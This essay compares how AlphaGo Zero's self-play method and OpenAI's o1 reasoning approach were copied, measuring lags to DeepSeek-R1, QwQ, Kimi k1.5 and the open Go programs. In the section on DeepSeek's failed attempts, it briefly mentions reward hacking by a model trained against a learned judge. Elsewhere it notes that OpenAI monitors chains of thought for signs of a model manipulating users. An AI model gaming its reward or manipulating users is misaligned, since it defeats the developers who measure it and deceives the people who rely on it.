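# Whether reasoning-model training spread as Go self-play did, from o1 to DeepSeek-R1

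## Learning from a checkable result, and how spread is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. This requires a score that tracks success, but no examples of good actions. In a board game, the score comes from the rules, which determine who has won. In much of mathematics and programming, a computer can produce the score by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running code against tests.

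In October 2017 the London laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that had reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without using any records of human play. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that had become good at competition mathematics through reinforcement learning, without first being trained to imitate worked solutions. Its name resembles AlphaGo Zero's, and the newsletter essay *DeepSeek Is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* (The Algorithmic Bridge, 2025) compared the two the day after DeepSeek's release.

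The comparison bears on how long an AI developer can keep a lead. Outsiders rebuilt DeepMind's method within months of the AlphaGo Zero paper. About four months after OpenAI first showed o1, DeepSeek-R1, the finished model released alongside R1-Zero, matched it on several tests. If such training mainly needs a checkable result, any skill whose results a computer can check should become cheap to copy soon after someone demonstrates it. But the copying may have depended on other things, such as what the leader chose to publish or an expensive starting model that few organisations could build.

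### The Go programs

Go is a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Chess programs had long used hand-written rules to judge positions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, recounts that nobody found rules of this kind that worked for Go, so the knowledge had to come from data.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo's neural networks (functions with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights) to propose moves and judge positions. The networks learned first from games between human experts and then from games the program played against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion five games to none, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion.

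AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and started with a network whose parameters were random, so its first games were random play. Before each move, the program looked ahead through possible continuations, a process called tree search. The network indicated which continuations to follow and how promising the resulting positions were. A move chosen after a search is usually better than the network's own first suggestion, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had picked and the eventual winner, then used the improved network in the search for the next round of games. Training in which a program plays itself and learns from who won is called self-play. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of self-play, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

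In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, calling the program AlphaZero. They gave it only the rules of each game and kept nearly all settings the same across chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program full of hand-tuned knowledge, after four hours of training, though DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games. The method was general, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game.

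### Language models trained to reason

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developer first trains it to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of writing. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. A base model holds a great deal of knowledge but often gets a hard question wrong if it has to answer at once. It does better when it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

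OpenAI's o1 made models of this kind widely known. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) announced o1 and the release of an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The full o1 followed on 5 December (VentureBeat, 2024). On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model at the time, solved 12%. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent on each answer. According to the full model's system card (OpenAI, 2024), the pretraining data included public data, private data from partners and datasets OpenAI had made itself. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how it computed the rewards, and it showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, partly for competitive reasons.

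DeepSeek's account was much fuller. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how R1-Zero was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the company's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The reward came from fixed checks. A mathematics answer had to appear in a set place, where a program could compare it with the correct one, and code had to pass prepared tests. The model also earned a reward for keeping its reasoning and answer in their marked places, but nobody graded the reasoning itself. A score computed this way is a verifiable reward, and training on it is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). During training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought also grew much longer, although it was not rewarded for length.

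R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at ordinary writing. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for the public, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of sample solutions in a readable, conversational style, then ran reinforcement learning, a second round of training on examples, and more reinforcement learning. R1 scored about the same as R1-Zero on AIME (79.8% against 77.9%), but on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well answers suit users' preferences, it scored 87.6 against R1-Zero's 24.7.

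R1-Zero does resemble AlphaGo Zero, but less closely than their names suggest. AlphaGo Zero easily beat its predecessor, while R1-Zero, as The Algorithmic Bridge noted, was slightly worse than R1. R1-Zero's training also had no opponent and no tree search. The model attempted questions from a fixed collection, which, unlike a self-play opponent, did not get harder as the model improved.

The "zero" in R1-Zero also covers less than it does in AlphaGo Zero, because it means only that the last stage of training used no human demonstrations. AlphaGo Zero's network started from random numbers, whereas R1-Zero started from a model that DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text included a large amount of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning. R1-Zero also relied on training questions and answers that people had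 prepared. *Absolute Zero*, which proposes a method that does without them, describes the same dependence in other "zero" methods of this type.

Developers can also produce a reasoning model with less compute by training one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. DeepSeek generated solutions with R1 and used them to train six smaller models from the openly available Qwen and Llama families, without running reinforcement learning on any of the six. DeepSeek (2025) reported that the two largest performed about as well as o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model.

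### Method, model and ability

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies on GPT-3 and similar models, defines diffusion as the spread of artifacts, meaning trained models, code, datasets and algorithmic insights. For Go and reasoning models, it is enough to distinguish methods from models and to add a third category, levels of ability. A method is a training recipe, consisting of the algorithm, the reward and the settings. A model is the set of parameters a training run produces. A level of ability is how well a system does on some set of tests, regardless of how it was achieved.

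DeepMind described its Go method in papers on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero but released neither code nor trained networks. In *ELF OpenGo* (2019), Facebook's AI researchers complained that this helped to make the approach "very difficult, if not impossible, to reproduce". They reproduced it with one training run that took nine days on 2,000 graphics processors. In *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, Tian and Zitnick (2018) announced the release of code and a trained network in May 2018, which let anyone download a Go player of professional strength or better without training one. *ELF OpenGo* reports that the program had 20 wins and no losses against top professionals.

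Outsiders could see o1's scores and pay to use the model, but OpenAI kept its training method and weights private. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, and expressly allowed distillation. It also described the training in a technical report. However, *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), from ARC Prize, the foundation behind a well-known reasoning test, called the release only "nearly" open source because DeepSeek had not published a reproducible way to generate the weights from scratch.

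It matters which of these somebody has copied, because the costs differ so much. Downloading R1 costs next to nothing and provides R1's ability, but not the means to train a better model. A rival that matches o1's scores with its own recipe has both the ability and a method, though possibly not OpenAI's.

Rethink Priorities uses "replication" only when a developer trains an identical architecture from random parameters and scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. Nobody could show that R1 replicates o1 in this sense, since OpenAI had not published o1's architecture. "Reproduction" is a looser term for any independent rerun of a training method that reaches a comparable result. ELF OpenGo is a reproduction in that sense. R1 matched o1's level of ability, but it is not a reproduction because OpenAI had not published a method in enough detail for DeepSeek to rerun it.

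### Which events to count between

A lag is the time between a leader reaching some level of ability and a follower reaching it. Both ends need an event with a date, and there are several candidates. The clock can start at:

- the first public demonstration, when the leader shows results or lets outsiders try the system
- the publication of the method, when outsiders get a description detailed enough to work from

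It can stop at:

- the first rival at a comparable level, whether or not anybody outside that rival can obtain the model
- the first open weights at that level, when anyone can download a model that performs as well
- the first independent reproduction, when outsiders rerun the method and get a comparable result

With two possible start dates and three possible end dates, a single episode has six possible lags, which can differ widely. OpenAI published the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. Rethink Priorities counts seven months until a rival, DeepMind, had produced a better model (Gopher), and 23 months until Meta completed a deliberate replication (OPT-175B) and shared its weights with researchers. The first lag measures how long OpenAI was alone at that level, and the second measures how long outside researchers waited before they could study such a model directly.

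Sometimes two of the stopping events coincide, as with Facebook's ELF OpenGo, which was both a reproduction and a release of open weights. With reasoning models, the two happened at different times. DeepSeek put a preview model on its website before it released any weights, and according to the DeepLearning.AI news item *Reasoning Revealed*, that model did about as well as o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving tests. The measured delay also depends on the starting date. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview but 46 days after the full o1. The Algorithmic Bridge counted from the full version and wrote of a "one-month delay".

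How closely R1 matched o1 depends on the test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the widest gap between them was about four percentage points, on a set of graduate-level science questions. On ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles meant to be unlike anything in the training data, ARC Prize measured 15.8% for R1 and 20.5% to 35% for o1, depending on how much computation o1 spent on each puzzle.

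Epoch AI, a research group, merges many benchmarks into one index to try to avoid depending on the choice of test. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months from January to May 2026. With the same data, the gap was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the earlier leading model. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

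All these counts depend on what companies choose to make public and when. Epoch AI cautions that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, so its figure may be too low. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 about four months earlier than it did, and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine months.

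## How many months the copying took in Go and in reasoning models

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best human players. Nineteen months later, in October 2017, AlphaGo Zero reached a higher level without learning from human games. Outsiders took much longer to match the first result than the second, so any comparison with reasoning models depends on which result we count from.

### Go, 2016 to 2019

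DeepMind published the first AlphaGo paper in January 2016, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in a match that ended on 15 March. Rivals were far behind. According to *Learning to Play*, Go programs had for years played no better than a strong amateur, and specialists had expected a program of grandmaster strength to take at least another decade.

Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, write that attempts to replicate this first AlphaGo "really went nowhere" because outsiders had trouble getting enough data. AlphaGo had first learned from hundreds of thousands of games between masters. They say copying took off only after AlphaGo Zero showed that self-play was enough.

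Games played in Banff, Canada, on 5 October 2017, 13 days before the AlphaGo Zero paper came out, count against this. DeepZenGo, a commercial program from Japan, played seven games there against three Taiwanese professionals, none of whom received a handicap. *Human and Smart Machine Co-Learning with Brain Computer Interface* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports that DeepZenGo won all seven. One of its opponents, Chun-Hsun Chou, was ranked 9 dan, the highest rank. When the same organisers began holding such matches in 2008, programs needed a head start of seven stones against top professionals.

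Seven games is a small sample, since a program that wins 65% of its games will win seven in a row about one time in twenty. DeepZenGo's opponents were also not of Lee Sedol's standing, and an engineer on the DeepZenGo team co-wrote the article. But the article names the players and quotes two of them, and neither thought the result was an accident. The games make it very likely that a company other than DeepMind had a program of professional strength or better within 19 months of the Lee Sedol match, though they do not prove that DeepZenGo had caught up with the AlphaGo of March 2016. The company may have had such a program well before then, since outsiders can date a closed program only by its public games.

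Besides DeepZenGo, the closed programs included Fine Art, from the Chinese internet company Tencent, and Golaxy, from a Chinese research group. Wu (2020) mentioned Golaxy in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* but knew of no publication that explained how it worked.

The programs outsiders could download at the time were much weaker. Also in Banff, a Taiwanese university team entered a program built on DarkForest, which Facebook's researchers had made freely available. It ran on modest hardware and lost all eight of its games against amateurs. DarkForest also fits poorly with the explanation about data, because its network had learned to predict moves from game records and Facebook had evidently found enough of them.

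Tanksley and Wunsch are therefore right about open reproductions of the first AlphaGo, in that nobody seems to have produced a strong one. They are wrong if "replication" includes privately reaching similar ability, because at least one competitor did so before the method spread to the public.

The AlphaGo Zero paper appeared on 18 October 2017, and the first public code followed within a week. On 24 October, Isla (2017) linked to Leela Zero in *Leela-zero project*, a thread on a Go players' forum. The program was by Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had earlier written a Go program called Leela. According to its project page, Leela Zero is a "fairly faithful reimplementation" of the system in DeepMind's paper, but the code came without a trained network. Pascutto estimated that recomputing DeepMind's network would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so he asked volunteers to share the work.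 Each volunteer ran a program at home that played games and uploaded them to a central server.

Leela Zero grew stronger slowly. The project started with small networks and moved to larger ones as the games accumulated, so it is hard to name the day it caught up with any other program. In 2020, Wu called it a "multi-year-long" effort.

The dates are clearer for its chess offshoot, Leela Chess Zero. According to Tanksley and Wunsch, its developers released the code in late 2017, it beat its first grandmaster in April 2018, and in February 2019 it won a cup competition between the top chess engines, playing on a par with the best conventional programs. It therefore reached grandmaster strength about four months after the AlphaZero paper, and the top of computer chess after 14 months. The volunteers had the method almost from the start and spent most of those months generating games.

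Facebook, which did not have to wait for volunteers, released ELF OpenGo with a trained network in May 2018, about seven months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. The program won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023). This is better evidence than DeepZenGo's seven games, because ELF OpenGo played more games against stronger opponents. Tencent also released an open-source program, PhoenixGo, which won a world competition for Go programs in 2018.

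KataGo followed in February 2019, 16 months after AlphaGo Zero. David Wu developed it at the trading firm Jane Street, and after 19 days of training it was stronger than ELF OpenGo, with about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computation. Wu kept the core of DeepMind's method but added several improvements, some of them specific to Go, such as training the network to predict who would own each point at the end of the game. He also trained a single network to play on boards of different sizes, while nearly all the earlier reproductions worked with only one size.

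DeepMind did not release AlphaGo Zero, so none of these programs played it. "Caught up" in Go therefore means reliably beating top professionals, a level well below AlphaGo Zero's. A record against professionals also measures only how a program handles normal play. Wang and colleagues trained opponents that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games by luring it into blunders, although those opponents lost to human amateurs.

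### Reasoning models, September 2024 to January 2025

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and published its scores alongside those of the stronger o1, which was not ready for release. On the 2024 AIME, o1-preview averaged 44.6% and o1 74.4%. Developers copying the work therefore had two levels to match, and they reached o1-preview's first.

DeepSeek took 69 days. On 20 November, DeepSeek (2024) put DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview on its website and announced "o1-preview-level performance" on AIME and on MATH, another collection of competition problems. The results in *Reasoning Revealed* are more mixed. The model was slightly ahead of o1-preview on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, with a rating of 1,450 against 1,428, but behind it on graduate-level science questions, a second programming test and a set of logic puzzles. Its AIME score ranged from 21%, below o1-preview's,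 to 66.7%, above it, depending on how long it reasoned. DeepSeek promised open weights but had not yet released them.

The first downloadable model in this range came a week later from Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, noted the release of QwQ-32B-Preview on 27 November and thought it "clearly inspired by" o1. Qwen's *QwQ* (2024), the team's download page, is dated 28 November, 77 days after o1-preview. Qwen reported 50.0% on AIME, a little above o1-preview, and 65.2% on the graduate-level science questions, where OpenAI had reported 73.3% for o1-preview. The weights had a permissive licence, but The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities* pointed out that Alibaba had not released enough for others to replicate the model fully.

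A difference of a few percentage points on AIME means little because the exam has only 15 problems, each worth almost seven points. OpenAI itself reported 44.6% for o1-preview in September and 42.0% in December. QwQ-32B-Preview seems to have been about as good as o1-preview at this kind of mathematics and worse at science.

OpenAI released the full o1 in ChatGPT on 5 December. On 17 December it began offering developers a newer version, trained further since the ChatGPT release, that scored 79.2% on AIME (OpenAI, 2024). Google released a reasoning model that month too, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a successor to o1. *OpenAI announces new o3 model* (2024) quotes François Chollet, creator of the ARC-AGI puzzles, as reporting that o3 scored 75.7% on them at the lower of two computing budgets.

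DeepSeek released R1 and its weights on 20 January 2025. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, launched its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 at about the same time. TestingCatalog's *ICYMI* dates the launch to 19 January, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025) says it followed R1's release. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on AIME and o1 scored 79.2%, according to georgezlin's *Kimi K1.5*.

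The two launches were so close together that neither company can have built its model from the other's report. Moonshot's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) states that earlier published work on reinforcement learning with language models had "not produced competitive results". If that is right, the two companies had little else to build on. DeepSeek and Moonshot both reached o1's level in mathematics in the same week, which makes it harder to attribute the result to a strength peculiar to DeepSeek.

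R1 was very close to o1 on most of the tests that have a checkable answer. *DeepSeek-R1* compares it with the version of 17 December:

- On AIME, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 79.2%, a difference of about a tenth of one problem.
- On MATH-500, a selection of 500 competition problems, R1 scored 97.3% and o1 96.4%.
- On Codeforces, R1 had a rating of 2,029 and o1 one of 2,061.
- On LiveCodeBench, which consists of recent programming problems, R1 scored 65.9% and o1 63.4%.
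- On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software faults to repair, R1 scored 49.2% and o1 48.9%.

Some gaps in the full results are wider than the four points on science questions. On Aider, a test of editing code in several programming languages, R1 scored 53.3% and o1 61.7%. DeepSeek attributes this to having done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking each attempt took too long. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, R1 scored 30.1%. DeepSeek lists 47.0% for o1, although OpenAI's figure for the December version is 42.6%. R1 scored only about five points higher than DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, which suggests that training a model to reason does not teach it many new facts.

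The close scores should be treated with some care, for two reasons. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, so the two companies may have run the tests differently. DeepSeek also pretrained the base model on text from as late as July 2024, some months after the 2024 AIME, so the training text could have included the test questions. DeepSeek deleted passages that shared a sequence of ten words with a test question, but its researchers admit that this kind of filter misses paraphrases.

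Neither problem affects Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in rankings adjusted for answer length and formatting. The votes covered all sorts of questions, so they are evidence that R1 and o1 were roughly equal in general use, but they don't confirm the exact figures for mathematics.

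### The lags side by side

The table compares the two records. A Go program counts as "comparable" if it can beat professionals, and a reasoning model does if its scores on mathematics tests are close to the leader's.

| Counted from | Counted to | Go | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | First comparable rival | 569 days at most (Lee Sedol match to DeepZenGo's wins) | 69 days (o1-preview to R1-Lite-Preview) |
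| First demonstration | First comparable open weights | About 26 months (Lee Sedol match to ELF OpenGo) | 77 days (o1-preview to QwQ-32B-Preview) |
| First results from the stronger successor | First comparable open weights | About 7 months (AlphaGo Zero to ELF OpenGo) | 130 days (o1's September scores to R1) |
| Public release of the stronger successor | First comparable open weights | DeepMind did not release AlphaGo Zero | 46 days (full o1 to R1) |
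| Publication of the method | First outside code | 6 days (AlphaGo Zero to Leela Zero) | OpenAI did not publish its method |
| Publication of the method | First independent reproduction | About 7 months (AlphaGo Zero to ELF OpenGo) | OpenAI did not publish its method |

Reasoning models spread much faster than Go self-play, counted from the first demonstration. The first rival arrived in about an eighth of the time it took in Go, and the first open weights in about a tenth. The 569-day lag for the first rival in Go is an upper limit, because DeepZenGo may have reached professional strength before anyone saw it in Banff. But even if it had done so a year earlier, the lag would still be almost three times as long as DeepSeek's 69 days.

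The difference is smaller if the Go count starts from AlphaGo Zero, with Facebook taking about seven months and DeepSeek a little over four. Facebook had a published method to follow, which makes DeepSeek's time look more impressive. Facebook also had a lower standard to meet in one respect, because ELF OpenGo counts as comparable for beating professionals, whereas R1 had to equal o1 itself. Nobody knows when an outside program first equalled AlphaGo Zero. If that took longer than seven months, as it may well have, the third row of the table understates how long the copying took in Go.

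On the other hand, AlphaGo Zero was less of a novelty than o1. By October 2017 programmers had been trying to build strong Go programs with neural networks for at least a year and a half, and Facebook had already built DarkForest. Some of the work on ELF OpenGo may therefore belong to the earlier, longer lag.

R1 came out 46 days after the full o1 and 34 days after the December version that DeepSeek used for its comparison. Both intervals understate how long the copying took. OpenAI had published o1's score of 74.4% in September, and from then on every competitor knew that a language model could do this well and that reinforcement learning had produced the result. DeepSeek had also passed that score before it finished R1, with R1-Zero, which scored 77.9%. The 130 days from OpenAI's September announcement are a better measure of how long others needed once they knew what was possible. The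 46 days measure how long OpenAI could sell access to the full o1 before customers had a free alternative of similar quality.

Go is ahead in the last two rows. Programmers could start running DeepMind's method six days after the paper appeared, and Facebook had a full reproduction with a strong network about seven months after it. Nobody could do either with o1. The first detailed public account of how to train a model to o1's level came from the followers in January 2025.

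R1 had also caught up with a model that was no longer OpenAI's best. Thirty-one days earlier, OpenAI had announced o3, which scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, against 15.8% for R1. Customers could not yet use o3, so R1 was level with the best model OpenAI had on sale, but DeepSeek was still behind what OpenAI had shown it could do.

### Work that went on before the announcements

All these lags are measured between public dates, but both leaders had their results for some time before announcing them. For Go, the direct evidence is a January 2017 *Nature* news item, cited by Lee and colleagues, which revealed that a mystery player on the internet had been an updated AlphaGo. DeepMind had therefore been testing a new version in secret while competitors were still working from the previous year's paper. OpenAI has not said when o1 first reached 74.4%, only that it had done so by 12 September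 2024, 84 days before customers got the full model.

Followers also withhold results. The lag in actual ability is the public lag, plus the time the leader withheld its result, minus the time the follower withheld its own. Suppose that OpenAI had o1's September results for three months before publishing them and that DeepSeek had an equally good model for one month before releasing R1. The real lag would then be about 190 days instead of 130. Nobody outside the two companies knows the true numbers. The same uncertainty applies to AlphaGo and DeepZenGo, but their public lag is so long that a few months either way would not change the comparison.

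The lag between the two releases also differs from the time spent copying, because DeepSeek already had some of what it needed when o1-preview came out on 12 September. Its researchers had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they later used for R1, earlier in 2024. They had also been building DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December and whose base model was the starting point for R1. They may have learned from o1-preview that the approach was worth a large investment. The 130-day lag therefore understates the work, but it may overstate the delay that o1's secrecy caused, since DeepSeek could not have trained R1 before the base model was finished.

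The final training runs took up little of the time in either field. Wu puts the whole training run for ELF OpenGo at about 16 days and Facebook gave nine, but either is a small part of the seven months. DeepSeek's training runs took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1, less than two weeks in all. Its researchers had first tried their method on a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, and moved to the full-sized model, with about 660 billion, only when the results looked promising. Leela Zero is the exception, because its volunteers had the code within days but lacked the computing power to use it quickly.

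## What the copiers could learn from the leader

Leela Zero's code appeared six days after the AlphaGo Zero paper because the paper described the learning algorithm and the design of the neural network. The rules of Go supplied the reward. Outsiders had to write their own code and train their own networks, but they knew which method they were reproducing. DeepSeek and the other companies that followed o1 had to work out the method as well.

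### What OpenAI revealed about o1

OpenAI published o1's test scores, which gave competitors a target. It also said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and it published two graphs of o1's accuracy against computation, one for training and one for answering. Competitors could learn from these which method to try, and that its results kept improving as OpenAI used more computation.

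OpenAI also said o1 had learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when stuck. It called the training "highly data-efficient", but left out the algorithm, the reward, the training questions and the base model.

OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought partly for competitive reasons and partly for user experience. It also wanted to keep the option of monitoring the chain, for instance for signs that the model was manipulating a user. Monitoring works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI did not train the chain to follow its content policies, and it did not want users to see text that might violate them. Competitors could have trained their own models on the full text, but they got only the eight sample chains in the announcement.

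### Guessing the recipe

In *O1 Replication Journey*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) built their first theory of o1 on those eight samples. The group, based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, measured the length of the reasoning chains, noted recurring words and asked two doctoral students in mathematics to trace the argument. The chains were longer for harder problems, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" marked places where the model reconsidered. This looked like a tree search, in which the problem is the root, the branches are possible next steps, and the program backs out of any branch that fails. To tell good branches from bad ones, the group turned to a process reward model, a second neural network that scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer.

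The researchers then wrote training examples that kept the mistakes and the corrections. Two versions of a small mathematics model scored about 8% higher on MATH-500 after training on 327 of these examples than after training on direct solutions. The experiment supports the claim that a model learns more from examples that include mistakes and corrections. Qin and colleagues went further than this evidence, believing they had decoded the most important component of o1, but they admitted that they could not yet verify their explanation of o1's success.

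The history of Go made tree search look even more plausible. In December 2024, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues published *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a roadmap for reproducing o1 that cited AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero as precedents. They reasoned that search finds better solutions than plain sampling, so a model trained on search results has better material to learn from. AlphaGo Zero had improved this way. They also wanted rewards for intermediate steps, because a single score at the end gives the model little guidance. Parts of the roadmap held up well. It put reinforcement learning at the centre, and it started from a pretrained model because a program that begins with random text has far too many possibilities to try.

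OpenAI's announcement may have encouraged the same guess. It reported that o1's AIME score rose from 74% to 93% when the model wrote 1,000 answers to each problem and a "learned scoring function" ranked them. The function ranked finished answers and revealed nothing about how OpenAI had trained o1, but readers who expected a learned judge could find one there. In the Interconnects newsletter essay *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (4 December 2024), Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) blamed OpenAI's presentation for making people think that o1 used search. He described o1 as a model writing one long chain of thought, so at least one outsider had this simpler picture before DeepSeek published R1.

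DeepSeek had tried both popular ideas, process reward models and tree search, and the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, lists them under "Unsuccessful Attempts". With process rewards, the researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels could be unreliable, and human labels were too slow to produce in bulk. Using a learned model as the judge also invites reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to raise its score without solving more problems.

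DeepSeek's tree search explicitly tried to follow AlphaGo and AlphaZero. DeepSeek prompted its language model to divide answers into marked steps, then searched through possible steps using a value model, a network that estimates how promising a partial answer is. It trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the process. But a language model can continue a text in far more ways than a chess player can continue a game, so DeepSeek capped the number of continuations at each point, and the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train, and without a good one the cycle of improvement did not start. Search did help when DeepSeek used it only to answer questions, with a value model it had trained beforehand.

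OpenAI may still have used search or process rewards for o1. DeepSeek's researchers caution that their failures with the two approaches do not rule out either one, and OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1. But R1 does show that a developer could match o1's scores without either approach.

Not knowing how OpenAI trained o1 delayed some followers more than others. The Shanghai group was exploring search trees in early October 2024, but by 22 November, 71 days after o1-preview's release, it had found a shortcut. In the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) prompted OpenAI's models to write out long solutions and trained a large Qwen mathematics model on tens of thousands of them. The trained model solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, against 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. The group had roughly matched o1-preview without learning OpenAI's training method,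 though a lead of one problem is too small to show that its model was better.

DeepSeek lost less time. Its researchers place both failures in the early stages of R1's development, and R1-Lite-Preview was on the company's website 69 days after o1-preview, so they can hardly have held DeepSeek up for more than a few weeks after OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek could also test its ideas on large models. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 report that *Nature* published in September 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues write that reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gains on AIME with the two small models they tried first. A university group could therefore have guessed the right recipe, tried it on a small model and given up.

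### Copying or parallel invention

DeepSeek may have rediscovered OpenAI's method after o1 showed that one existed, or it may have been heading there already. Several of the ingredients were public before September 2024. Guo and colleagues cite STaR, a 2022 method in which a model writes chains of thought and then trains on those that lead to correct answers. DeepSeek had published another ingredient, the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO, in February 2024 with a mathematics model called DeepSeekMath. GRPO was useful but replaceable. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, PPO, a standard algorithm from 2017, performed almost as well after careful tuning, though it needed more memory and computation.

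In November 2024 Ai2 published Tülu 3, a family of models whose last stage of training also used checkable rewards. Latent Space's *The RLVR Revolution* (2025) credits the Tülu 3 paper with first proposing this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) that Ai2 normally ran hundreds of reinforcement learning steps, whereas DeepSeek ran thousands for R1-Zero. He regarded the first stages of R1's training as scaled-up versions of ideas that people had already discussed at length.

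Moonshot launched Kimi k1.5 too close to R1 for either Moonshot or DeepSeek to have copied the other. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot trained its model by reinforcement learning without tree search or a process reward model. Both companies could have inferred this method from OpenAI's hints or arrived at it from the earlier research.

One experiment might show that DeepSeek was already taking this approach before o1. Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had released in August 2024. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, while Alibaba's own tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B scored 7.9%. The sentence describing the work could mean that DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1's launch or only that the Qwen model dates from before then. The second reading fits better with the stated purpose, which was to use a base model that could not have been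 trained on o1-style reasoning. The result also contrasts with DeepSeek's failures with other small models, although Qwen2-Math was specialized for mathematics and may have been easier to improve.

The case for copying rests on the order of events and on what DeepSeek wrote. All the ingredients had been available for months, yet no outside group announced a model at o1's level until OpenAI had done so. *DeepSeek-R1* credits the o1 models with being first to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought, and it acknowledges that earlier work with process rewards, reinforcement learning and search had not produced comparable results. The timing alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because base models were improving quickly in 2024. Once they were good enough, several companies might have reached the same result at about the same time without copying the first.

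DeepSeek and Moonshot probably reinvented the recipe themselves but got the confidence to spend heavily on it from OpenAI. Lambert similarly concluded from R1 that a new technical recipe rarely protects a company for long, because the knowledge usually gets out through a proof of concept or a leak. For o1, the proof of concept may have been enough. Lambert mentions rumours that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning without worked examples, but DeepSeek could have learned little from them about how to make it work.

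### The charge that R1 learned from OpenAI's outputs

DeepSeek could also have learned from OpenAI's models by distilling them. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of a *Nature* news article, describes media reports from January 2025 that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. This was possible even though OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought. Huang and colleagues got usable solutions from OpenAI's models through careful prompting, and described the practice as widespread and often undisclosed.

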